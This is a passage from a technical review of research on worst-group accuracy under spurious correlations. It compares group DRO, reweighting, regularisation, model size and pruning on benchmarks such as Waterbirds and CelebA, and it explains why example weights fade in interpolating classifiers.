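Stopping early reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 6.7% on Waterbirds and from 41.1% to 25.0% on CelebA, but made almost no difference on MultiNLI. The drop on Waterbirds is expected from the order of learning described earlier. At a batch size of 128, one epoch of Waterbirds is about 38 parameter updates. By then the network has learned to use the background but has hardly begun to fit the exceptions, so its worst-group accuracy is just 7.1% even on the training examples.

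With group DRO, the same early stop gave 86.0% on Waterbirds, 88.3% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. The weights are most effective early in training, so stopping then preserves their effect and leaves less time for memorisation. On the two image datasets, early-stopped networks often did better on test images than on training images, probably because the training figures include predictions from earlier in the epoch, when the network was less accurate.

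Improving worst-group accuracy modestly reduced average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues put the drop at one to three points for early-stopped group DRO compared with early-stopped ERM. Compared with ERM after standard training, the drop was 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI.

The L2 penalty did not help on every dataset. On MultiNLI, Sagawa and colleagues tried seven coefficients between 0.01 and 10 with BERT, and none improved worst-group accuracy over training without a penalty. Early stopping did work on this dataset.

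### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong penalty, small groups overfit more than large ones. In the group DRO network for Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss that is larger for smaller groups:

max over g of [ L(g, θ) + C/√n(g) ]

Here n(g) is the number of training examples in group g, and C is a tuned constant. The square root comes from statistical theory, where bounds on overfitting often shrink in proportion to 1/√n. On Waterbirds the best value was C = 2, which adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for landbirds on land. Training then continues to concentrate on waterbirds on land until their loss is 0.23 lower than that of landbirds on land. In an ERM objective, or any other weighted average with fixed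 weights, the extra terms would only add a constant, which has no effect on training.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the groups differed less in how much they overfitted, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Setting C too high overcompensates, and at C = 4 the small groups of Waterbirds did better while the large ones did worse.

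### Plain reweighting with tuned regularisation

Fixed weights can work almost as well as group DRO on image data if researchers tune the regularisation. Sagawa and colleagues tuned the L2 penalty and stopping epoch for ERM, reweighting (group-balanced sampling) and group DRO with the group adjustment. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for reweighting and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9% respectively. On MultiNLI, a text dataset, reweighting scored 64.8%, below both ERM (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%).

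Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, searched more widely, trying 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size, L2 penalty and other settings for each method and running each five times. They chose the best settings and epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data, then repeated the selection using only networks with a weak penalty (0.0001) and no early stopping. The last two columns compare the averages over the four datasets.

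| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average, tuned | Average, weakly regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 70.2% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Without strong regularisation, reweighting lost 12 points and was only 2.3 points better than ERM, while subsampling lost 1.5 points. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding that removing examples has a lasting effect and weighting them does not. Reweighting and group DRO also tended to reach their best worst-group accuracy early in training and then decline, while subsampling was more stable.

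The ERM results are more surprising, because Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on Waterbirds, almost matching the 86.0% that Sagawa and colleagues got from early-stopped group DRO. Comparing that 86.0% with the 6.7% for early-stopped ERM therefore exaggerates what group DRO adds. Stopping after one epoch is a particularly bad choice for ERM, and the best ERM network on Waterbirds had trained for about 257 epochs. ERM's training objective ignores groups, but choosing its settings by worst-group accuracy still uses group information. It remains unclear why the earlier search by Sagawa and colleagues, which also selected on worst-group accuracy, reached only 63.7%. That search covered fewer settings and kept the batch size at 128, whereas the best ERM run of Idrissi and colleagues used a batch size of 4.

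The best settings for reweighting on Waterbirds were quite different, with an L2 coefficient of 1 and only three epochs of training. Idrissi and colleagues point out that such a short run resembles subsampling. In three epochs, group-balanced sampling makes about 3,600 draws from the 3,498 images of landbirds on land, and because of repeats it covers only about 64% of them. It draws each image of a waterbird on land about 64 times. But the five best reweighting runs stopped after 89 epochs on average, though this varied widely.

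On MultiNLI, group DRO scored more than eight points higher than every other method. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because the spurious attribute matters less in this dataset. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features anyway, and full balancing may do more harm than good. Group DRO can adjust its weights during training, which may suit a weaker correlation better.

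Reweighting also loses its benefit during long training in newer networks. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned ConvNeXt-V2 on image data and BERT on text until the training loss was very low. They balanced classes instead of groups, either by sampling rare classes more often or by giving their losses more weight. On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training and was finally no better than without balancing. They believe the networks overfitted the minority group within the rarer class, such as blond men, whose photographs receive the same extra weight as those of blond women. Stopping training early, at a well-chosen point, seemed to prevent most of the decline.

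### Differentially private training

Differential privacy offers another way to keep a network from memorising individual examples. It limits how much any one training example can influence the result. Let T(S) be the network that a randomised training method T produces from dataset S. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and any set K of possible networks,

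Pr[T(S) ∈ K] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(S′) ∈ K] + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ mean stricter privacy, which directly limits leave-one-out memorisation. The standard training method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise.

*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proved that private training also limits the expected gap between training and test accuracy, even in small groups, to at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1). When δ is negligible, the limit is 5 percentage points for ε = 0.1 but 76 points for ε = 2. The paper's CelebA experiments included values of ε between 2 and 12, where the bound is too loose to guarantee much, so the evidence for the method is mainly empirical.

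The networks were trained on CelebA for the full 50 epochs, without an L2 penalty or early stopping. The table gives their accuracy on blond men, the smallest group.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 42% |
| Weighted losses | 99% | 49% |
| Group-balanced sampling | 100% | 38% |
| Private training | 41% | 29% |
| Private training with group-balanced sampling | 96% | 85% |

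The pattern resembles that of the L2 penalty and early stopping. Private training alone made the result worse, balancing alone made little difference, and the two together doubled test accuracy. Accuracy also rose for blond women, from 80% to 92%, but fell from 97% to 91% for non-blond women and from 100% to 92% for non-blond men.

Kulynych and colleagues also tested weighted losses with a tuned L2 penalty and early stopping. Accuracy on the worst group of CelebA reached 89.0%, compared with 49% without regularisation. The same kind of tuning raised ERM's accuracy from 42% to 73.0%, which supports the finding of Idrissi and colleagues that carefully chosen regularisation can also help ERM.

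When privacy is not needed, adding noise to the gradients without capping them may be enough. With weighted losses on CelebA, this gave 88.5%, about the same as the L2 penalty. With group-balanced sampling on CivilComments, it gave 71.9%, compared with 64.3% for an L2 penalty, but on MultiNLI the gain was only 0.4 points.

Balanced sampling partly conflicts with privacy, because sampling rare examples more often gives each of them more influence, and the privacy guarantee depends on the highest sampling probability. This is a particular problem for very small groups. On iNaturalist, a wildlife dataset whose smallest group has 309 of the 550,000 training images, private training with balanced sampling reached 51.4% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 70.6% for balanced sampling with an L2 penalty.

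### Choosing the penalty and the stopping epoch

*Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference* (2024) compared four methods that balance groups (group DRO, upsampling, subsampling and a data-mixing method) with and without early stopping. Early stopping generally improved results, especially in the worst group. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) proves that if training stops at the right time before interpolation, the average error approaches the lowest possible value as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that this stopping time is known, and it does not consider groups separately.

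In practice, it is hard to identify the right time to stop training. Kulynych and colleagues found that, in networks trained with balanced sampling, worst-group test accuracy varied widely between epochs, and the gap between training and test accuracy sometimes opened very early. Researchers therefore pick the epoch using validation data with group labels, but the smallest group may have few validation examples. For instance, CelebA's validation set has 182 blond men. If a network classifies 85% of them correctly, the standard error is about 2.6 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two epochs may be due to chance.

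*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested group DRO and other correction methods with little data and very strong spurious correlations. The validation sets contained so few minority examples that choosing models and settings became unreliable.

Penalising the network's internal representation of the data may also work better than shrinking all the parameters. In *Elastic Representation* (2025), this gave significantly higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA than ERM with an L2 penalty, with little loss of average accuracy. The strength of the penalty still needs tuning, because a weak one leaves the spurious correlation in place and a very strong one overwhelms the classification loss.

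## Experiments on model size and pruning

Early stopping and strong L2 penalties keep a large network from fitting every training example. A small network cannot fit them all anyway, so reweighting should work on it without extra regularisation. Experiments on small models largely confirm this, but other researchers have found that larger models do no worse on minority groups and sometimes do better.

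### Reweighting in small and large models

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained models of many sizes with group reweighting and little or no L2 penalty. On CelebA they used a ten-layer residual network and varied its width, which sets the number of channels in each layer. At width 1, the network's worst-group error was 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. As they increased the width towards 96, training error fell to zero but worst-group test error rose above 60%.

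On Waterbirds, they varied model size by training logistic regressions on between 1 and 10,000 "random features". To compute these, they passed every photograph through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, multiplied the resulting features by a random matrix and set negative values to zero. With 90 random features, worst-group error was 17.7% in training and 26.6% in testing. Among the models that fitted every training image, the lowest worst-group test error was 42.4%.

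Average test error fell as the models grew, so anyone looking only at the average would have chosen the largest ones. In the interpolating models, test error was highest in the smallest groups, which were blond men and waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues repeated the experiments with ERM. The table gives worst-group test error, including results on an artificial dataset described below.

| Dataset | Best small model, reweighted | Interpolating models, reweighted | ERM, any size |
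|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | over 60% for wide networks | over 50% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best | about 44% |
| Artificial data | 28.5% | about 55% | over 48% |

ERM did badly at every size. Reweighting helped a great deal in small models, but in large ones it did little or no better than ERM. Size therefore mattered mainly because larger models lost the benefit of reweighting.

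Using a very small model is still a poor way to keep that benefit. The width-1 network had an average error of 11.3% on CelebA, compared with 4.6% for the widest ERM network. Its worst-group error was also higher than the 16.7% that Sagawa and colleagues reached in 2019 by reweighting a ResNet-50 with tuned regularisation. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was 26.6% for the small model and 12.0% for the regularised ResNet-50. The architectures differ too much for a clean comparison, but these results favour regularising a large network over shrinking it.

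An L2 penalty also changed the effect of size. With a coefficient of 0.1, large reweighted models no longer fitted all their training data, and their worst-group error was much lower than with a weak penalty or none. The penalty made little difference to small models. The best model on CelebA and on the artificial data was still small, while on Waterbirds larger models did better. With a coefficient of 10, large models outperformed small ones on both Waterbirds and the artificial data. Sagawa and colleagues did not test this stronger penalty on CelebA, where each penalty would have needed its own learning rate.

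### Majority share and feature noise

The artificial dataset let Sagawa and colleagues control the properties that might make size harmful. It has 3,000 training examples, of which 90% are bias-aligned. As before, y is the label and a is the spurious attribute, each either +1 or −1. Each input contains 100 core values and 100 spurious values:

core value = y + noise with variance 100

spurious value = a + noise with variance 1

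A single core value is almost useless for predicting the label, but averaging all 100 reduces the noise variance to 1, and the sign of the average matches the label about 84% of the time. The average of the spurious values has a noise variance of 0.01, so its sign almost always matches the spurious attribute *a*, which matches the label in 90% of the training examples. A rule based on the spurious values is therefore wrong on 300 training examples, while a rule based on the core values is wrong on about 480.

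Sagawa and colleagues suggest that large models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. They also developed this idea into a theorem for linear models. Here, that solution is to use the spurious values and memorise the 300 exceptions. If a model is too small to memorise the exceptions, they remain errors, and reweighting increases how much those errors add to the loss. The number of examples to memorise only roughly predicts which solution a model learns, because a model can combine both kinds of value.

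They trained the same random-feature model as on Waterbirds, again with reweighting. Large models made almost no errors in the majority groups but failed on new minority examples, even though they fit every minority example in training. Since the groups differ only in how y and a are combined, the large models must have relied on the spurious values.

They then varied two settings. One was the majority share, the proportion of bias-aligned examples. The other was the ratio of the two noise variances:

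r = (core noise variance) / (spurious noise variance)

A high r means the spurious values are more informative about a than the core values are about y. In the default dataset, r is 100. Overparameterisation increased worst-group error only when both the majority share and r were high enough. When all groups were the same size, large models had lower worst-group error than any small model. Small models outperformed large ones only when r was 1 or more.

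Raising the majority share hurt both small and large models, but raising r hardly affected small ones. Sagawa and colleagues changed r by altering only the spurious noise, so the best possible rule based on core values stayed the same.

In a further test, they removed the link to the spurious attribute by centring the spurious values on zero. A large model then had the lowest worst-group error, which is good evidence that size alone was not the cause. Bayat and colleagues' results on artificial data, described earlier, support this conclusion, since their model failed on new minority examples only when it had random values to memorise.

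In photographs, however, a network may rely on a shortcut for reasons other than low noise. Sagawa and colleagues note that the core feature might allow accurate classification but require a more complex function, which training would be less likely to find. Their artificial data do not cover that case.

### Larger pretrained models under ERM

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied the case where group labels are unavailable and training has to use ERM. They compared networks from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152, VGG networks of several depths, and ResNet-18 and MobileNet at different widths. For text, they varied the depth and width of BERT. They started some networks from pretrained weights and others from random ones, and trained them until average training accuracy was at or near 100%.

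Increasing the size did not raise worst-group error in any of these series. It made little difference for networks trained from scratch, while larger pretrained networks did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Pham and colleagues found that worst-group error on Waterbirds fell by about 18% from ResNet-18 to ResNet-152. On CelebA, size had no clear effect, either for hair colour or for a second task with lipstick as the label and earrings as the spurious attribute.

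They also used ERM to repeat the width and random-feature experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. Worst-group error on Waterbirds and on the hair-colour task fell somewhat as the models grew, then levelled off near 50%. This agrees with the earlier paper's ERM results.

Pham and colleagues recommend larger pretrained models when group labels are unknown, but size did not make up for the missing labels. They list worst-group accuracies for ERM of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI. The regularised group DRO networks from 2019 scored 10 to 45 points higher.

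### Class balancing changes the trend

LaBonte and colleagues also varied the size of their pretrained networks, using six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2 for images and five of BERT for text, with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. They again used no early stopping, and compared training on the original data with training after balancing the classes, which requires no group labels.

Larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy when the balancing method suited the dataset. Scaling raised it by up to 12 percentage points among models that interpolated and up to 40 points among those that did not. Part of the 40-point gain may reflect how badly very small language models do on a hard task. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased, most sharply on CivilComments.

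The suitable method depended on which classes contained the smallest groups. LaBonte and colleagues found that discarding examples until the classes were equal in size helped on CelebA, because it kept all the blond men while removing many non-blond people. On Waterbirds it harmed performance on the worst group. There are 3.31 times as many landbirds as waterbirds, so equalising the classes leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water.

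The effect of interpolation varied by dataset. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well beyond the size at which models could fit every training example. On CivilComments, it fell slightly after that point. On MultiNLI, no BERT model interpolated the training data, and larger models did much better. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the ratio r in the artificial dataset might help explain these differences, but they did not measure it.

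They also reran Pham and colleagues' ResNet experiments with class balancing. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy then increased much more clearly with model size, whether they trained the whole network or only its last layer. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend.

### Very wide models under ERM

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, offer a mathematical explanation of why very wide models can rely on a shortcut even without an L2 penalty. They split each input into a core part c and a spurious part s, each with d values, and let f be the trained model. They measure reliance on the shortcut as

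Cov( f(c′, s), y )

where y is the label that belongs to c and s, and c′ is the core part of an unrelated example. With images, this amounts to putting a truck on the blue background of a boat photograph and checking whether the output still shifts towards "boat". If the model ignores the background, the covariance is zero.

They first analysed linear regression in which the label depends only on the core part and random noise. With more training examples than parameters and no L2 penalty, the expected covariance is zero. A moderate penalty makes it positive, because the penalty keeps parameters small and a spurious part that varies strongly along a few directions can produce a large output with small parameters. A very strong penalty shrinks all outputs, so the covariance returns to zero.

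They then proved that a random-feature model with far more features than training examples makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression with an L2 penalty. If λ is the actual penalty, p the number of random features and n the number of training examples, the equivalent penalty is

(2d/n) · κ + (2d/p) · λ/μ²

Here μ measures the linear part of the activation function (the function applied to each random feature), and κ is the strength of its nonlinear part relative to its linear part. The first term is positive even when λ is zero. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the equivalent penalty was about 0.05 for one common activation function and a tenth of that for a nearly linear one. The model with the common activation function clearly relied on the spurious part, while the model with the nearly linear one hardly did.

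The first term does not depend on p, so once a model is very wide, widening it further should barely change its reliance on the shortcut. This fits the flat ERM results of Sagawa and colleagues. Bombari and Mondelli also found that a two-layer network trained on coloured digits, and on photographs of boats and trucks, kept a substantial covariance with almost no penalty. But their theory concerns regression with squared error and no example weights, so it does not explain how size makes reweighting fail.

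The analysis also applies to choosing a penalty. Under the conditions of one theorem, the penalty that minimises average test loss lies in a range where reliance on the shortcut is still rising. When the test data contain the same correlation, using the shortcut improves predictions, so tuning for average performance does not remove that reliance.

### Why the results on size differ

The experiments differ in several ways at once:

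| Experiment | Training | What increased | Pretraining | Worst group as size increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, CelebA | Group reweighting | Width | None | Much worse |
| Sagawa and colleagues, Waterbirds | Group reweighting | Random features | Same network at every size | Worse |
| Pham and colleagues, from scratch | ERM | Depth or width | None | Little change |
| Pham and colleagues, pretrained | ERM | Depth or width | Separate for each size | Better or unchanged |
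| LaBonte and colleagues | Suitable class balancing | Network size | Separate for each size | Mostly better |

The training objective explains much of the disagreement. Group reweighting greatly reduces worst-group error in small models, but larger models can lose this benefit. With ERM, that error is already high in small models, so it has little room to rise as size increases. LaBonte and colleagues make the conflict look sharper than it is by describing the earlier size experiments as ERM without class balancing, when the harmful effect of size in those experiments appeared with group reweighting.

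Pretraining probably explains why larger models sometimes improve. A larger pretrained network has more capacity to memorise, but it may also have learned better features for recognising birds or understanding sentences. The Waterbirds experiment with random features partly separates these effects. All its models started from the same ResNet-18 features, so additional random features increased capacity without adding information about the photographs, and worst-group error rose. When LaBonte and colleagues trained only the last layer, each larger ResNet supplied its own features, and worst-group error fell.

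The weights can lose their effect even in pretrained models. The Waterbirds features came from a pretrained network, and LaBonte and colleagues saw the benefit of class weights disappear during long training of pretrained models. The choice between depth and width explains little, since Pham and colleagues varied both and found similar trends. Larger models kept improving on Waterbirds and CelebA after they could fit all the training data, so interpolation alone does not make size harmful.

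None of these experiments applied group reweighting to pretrained networks of increasing size, each trained to interpolation without a strong penalty. Such a test would show whether better features can compensate for the fading influence of the group weights.

### Ordinary pruning harms rare examples

Pruning removes parameters from a large network, usually so that it needs fewer resources to run. Because this reduces capacity, it might also limit memorisation. Hooker et al. found that pruning worsens predictions on rare and atypical examples, but You et al. cite them for the opposite claim to partly justify their own pruning method.

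Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, gradually removed the smallest weights of image networks during training. They trained 30 networks at each pruning level to separate the effect of pruning from random variation. On ImageNet, removing 90% of the weights reduced average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but the change in 637 of the 1,000 classes differed significantly from the overall change. The classes that lost accuracy lost much more on average than the others gained.

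They also looked for images on which the most common prediction of the pruned networks differed from that of the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, the predictions differed on about 10% of ImageNet test images and 16% of CelebA test images, although average accuracy on CelebA had dropped by less than one percentage point. Even the unpruned networks classified only 40% of these ImageNet images and 50% of these CelebA images correctly.

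In one study, 85 participants judged a sample of the ImageNet images. Among images affected by pruning, 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of other images. About 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of what pruned networks lose is therefore memorised noise, but much of it is useful knowledge about hard cases. On CelebA, pruning also disproportionately affected images with rare attributes. Hooker and colleagues conclude that networks use much of their extra capacity for unusual examples, and connect this with Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorisation can help on rare types of example.

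Storing weights less precisely did less harm than removing them. Converting the ImageNet networks to 8-bit whole numbers significantly affected 119 classes, far fewer than pruning 90% of the weights did.

These results concern ordinary training, and most atypical ImageNet images are not bias-conflicting. Still, the results match the effect of adding a strong L2 penalty to ERM, which lowered accuracy most in the minority groups.

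### Choosing neurons with a reweighted loss

Pruning can have a different effect when the choice of what to remove depends on a reweighted loss. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) searched ordinarily trained networks for subnetworks that rely less on the spurious attribute. Their method, BISE, freezes the original weights and trains only a score for each neuron or filter, removing those with negative scores.

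BISE chooses the scores to minimise the group-reweighted loss plus a term that measures how well an extra classifier can identify the spurious attribute from the network's internal features. It therefore needs labels for the spurious attribute, or guesses at them, but no unbiased training set. The table gives accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, except for CivilComments, where it gives worst-group accuracy.

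| Dataset | Original network | Pruned network | Pruned network after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, 1% bias-conflicting | 88.9% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Biased MNIST, 0.3% bias-conflicting | 66.1% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% bias-conflicting | 47.2% | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% bias-conflicting | 26.9% | 23.1% | 42.4% |
| CelebA | 76.5% | 89.7% | 91.8% |
| CivilComments | 59.6% | 80.4% | 81.0% |

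The pruned network was usually much better than the original, even though none of its remaining weights had changed. This supports the earlier finding that networks which rely on shortcuts have often also learned useful core features. On CelebA, BISE removed about 68% of the parameters.

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested the parts of their method on Biased MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples. Training the scores with the ordinary loss gave 91.9% accuracy, and reweighting that loss gave 96.0%. Adding the term for the spurious attribute raised accuracy only to 96.1%, though it allowed somewhat more pruning. Removing the filters with the smallest weights never improved on the original network, and removing filters at random quickly reduced accuracy. So making the network smaller was not enough to improve accuracy, and the reweighted loss accounted for more than half of the method's gain.

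Reweighting may work here because the method has so little freedom to memorise. It can only keep or discard whole neurons, and there are far fewer scores than weights. However, fine-tuning updates all the remaining weights with the reweighted loss and still raised accuracy, which complicates this explanation. The main comparisons do not include the original network after the same fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much of the final accuracy depends on pruning.

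The method also has practical limits. With only 1% bias-conflicting examples in Corrupted CIFAR-10, the pruned network did worse than the original before fine-tuning, and its accuracy varied greatly between runs. On CivilComments, the 80.4% came from choosing the best set of neurons on validation data, while the set from the end of training reached only 67.9%. On a dataset with two spurious attributes, accuracy on images that conflicted with both rose only from 5.2% to 7.7%, and to 13.7% after fine-tuning.

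### Large pretrained models for tables

Recent tests on tabular data show that large-scale pretraining does not remove the problem. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) studied models such as TabPFN-3 in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. These networks are pretrained on many tables and classify a new row by comparing it with labelled rows from the same dataset, which they receive as part of the input.

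In a simulation where two majority groups made up 90% of the labelled rows, TabPFN-3's accuracy averaged about 66% across groups but was only 31% in the worst group. When it classified a row from a minority group, it typically placed 23% of its attention (the weight it gives each labelled row) on rows from the same group, compared with 97% for majority rows.

On five real datasets, including income and credit-default data, TabPFN-3's worst-group accuracy averaged 47.9%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network raised this only to 48.0%. XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, reached 46.0%, and several other large tabular models scored between about 47% and 49%.

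Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of TabPFN-3 with either ERM or group DRO. They estimated the groups for group DRO by clustering the model's internal features, so they didn't need true group labels. The table gives average worst-group accuracy on the five datasets.

| Part trained | Share of parameters | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component that scales attention | 0.016% | 47.3% | 72.6% |
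| Added input layer | 0.06–0.16% | 45.5% | 66.6% |
| Decoder, which makes the final prediction | 0.8% | 48.7% | 71.9% |
| Everything except the decoder | 99.2% | 48.4% | 68.9% |
| Whole network | about 100% | 48.0% | 69.0% |

Under ERM, the number of trainable parameters made little difference. Group DRO worked best with the fewest trainable parameters and worst with the second fewest, so it also matters which part of the network is trained. Group DRO still improved worst-group accuracy by 21 points when it trained the whole network, so having many trainable parameters did not stop it from helping. These models had probably memorised their minority examples less than the interpolating image networks had. Training only the attention component was also faster, taking about 24 seconds per result compared with 247 for group DRO on the whole network.

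## Theory: why example weights drop out of the solution

In many of the experiments above, example weights had little lasting effect on models that fit all their training data. Researchers have proved why this happens in linear classifiers and, under stronger assumptions, in neural networks. It happens because of how the loss function behaves on examples the model already classifies correctly, so some changes to the loss can keep the weights effective.

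### The maximum-margin limit

A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a parameter, adds up the results to get a score θ · x, and predicts the label from the sign of the score. Training example i, whose label yᵢ is +1 or −1, has the margin

mᵢ = yᵢ (θ · xᵢ)

The training data are separable if some θ gives every example a positive margin, so that the classifier can interpolate.

On separable data, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−m)) has no minimum. Once every margin is positive, doubling θ doubles the margins and lowers the loss. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves θ a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, therefore enlarges θ without limit. The predictions depend only on the direction of θ. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved which direction θ approaches in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*.

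At large margins, the logistic loss and the size of its slope are both very close to e^(−m), so an example's influence on the next step shrinks exponentially as its margin grows. Suppose two examples have margins of 1 and 1.2 when θ has length 1. At length 10 the margins are 10 and 12, and the first example has e² ≈ 7.4 times as much influence. At length 100 it has nearly 500 million times as much. Eventually only the examples closest to the boundary, called support vectors, have any real effect on θ, and its direction becomes a combination of those examples alone. The same condition defines the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training example:

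maximise, over all θ of length 1, the smallest margin yᵢ (θ · xᵢ)

This separator depends on the positions and labels of the examples, but not on how much each example counts.

After t steps, the parameters are

θ(t) = θ̂ · log t + ρ(t)

where θ̂ points in the maximum-margin direction and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The result holds from any starting point if the steps are small enough, and it extends to the cross-entropy loss used for several classes. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) reports the same limit for large constant steps. Other training algorithms can have different limits, however. Soudry and colleagues mention Adam, a widely used algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter.

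### A weight shifts the margin by its logarithm

Multiplying an exponential loss by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w))

Weighting an example by w has the same effect as subtracting log w from its margin before calculating the loss. On Waterbirds, each waterbird on land has 62.5 times the weight of a landbird on land, and log 62.5 is about 4.1, so the two images have equal influence when the waterbird's margin is about 4.1 higher.

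If the landbird's margin is 5, the waterbird's is 9.1, about 80% larger, and the boundary lies clearly further from the waterbird. If the margins are 500 and 504.1, they differ by less than 1%. Only the ratio matters, because enlarging θ multiplies every margin by the same factor without moving the boundary.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2022) gives an even shorter argument for whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times. The copies all lie at the same point, so they don't change which boundary is furthest from its nearest example.

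The weights do affect θ. If we repeat Soudry and colleagues' calculation of ρ(t) with weights, we find that in the simplest case each support vector's margin includes an added log w term. This term stays constant while the rest of the margin grows with log t.

### Why the effect fades slowly

Take two training examples that the model fits independently, each through its own parameter. Under an exponential loss, each margin grows at the rate w · e^(−m). Starting from zero, it reaches

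m(t) = log(1 + wt)

The table compares a weight of 1 with a weight of 62.5.

| Training time t | Margin, weight 1 | Margin, weight 62.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 18.0 | 1.3 |
| 1 trillion | 27.6 | 31.8 | 1.15 |

The difference soon settles at 4.1, while the ratio falls towards 1 very slowly. Reaching a margin of 500 in this example would take about 10²¹⁷ units of time, so training never gets close to the limit. This fits Byrd and Lipton's observation that the effect of the weights was still fading long after their networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Early stopping preserves the effect because the margins are still small, so a shift of 4.1 is large relative to them.

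Soudry and colleagues proved that over t steps the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps. Nacson, Savarese and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the second rate improves to log t/√t for linear models with exponential loss if the steps grow to compensate for the shrinking gradients. The example weights should then lose their effect much sooner.

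### Fixed weights in linear models and deep networks

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved the weighted version of the linear result. They assume separable data, an exponential loss and weights between 1/M and M, which they then rescale to sum to one. After t steps, the distance to the maximum-margin direction is at most a constant times

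(log n + D + M) / (γ · log t)

Here n is the number of examples and γ is the largest margin that a θ of length 1 can achieve. D measures how much the weights differ from each example's share in the maximum-margin solution, which is zero for all examples except support vectors. The weights affect the numerator but not the limit, so they can change only how quickly training approaches it. Extra weight on examples near the boundary makes D smaller and speeds up training.

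For deep networks, Xu and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the parameters and let its strength shrink to zero. The smallest margin of the best solution, after rescaling the parameters to length 1, then approaches the largest possible value whatever the example weights. They assume that the network fits every training example at some point and that the loss has an exponential tail. They also assume that multiplying all the parameters by a constant c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, which is true of networks with the ReLU activation function and no bias terms.

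The output must also change smoothly with the parameters, with a bounded slope. No network with several layers can meet both this condition and the scaling condition exactly, because the slope of its output grows with its parameters.

The result for deep networks is also weaker than the linear one, because it concerns the best solution to the penalised problem, which training may not find, and determines only the size of the smallest margin. Two deep networks could have the same smallest margin and still classify new photographs differently. As Zhao and Thrampoulidis point out, nobody has proved that gradient descent always finds the overall maximum-margin solution, even in a two-layer network without activation functions.

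### Weights that change during training

Group DRO changes its weights at every step, so results for fixed weights do not cover it. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies all methods that minimise a weighted average of the losses, including those that update the weights during training.

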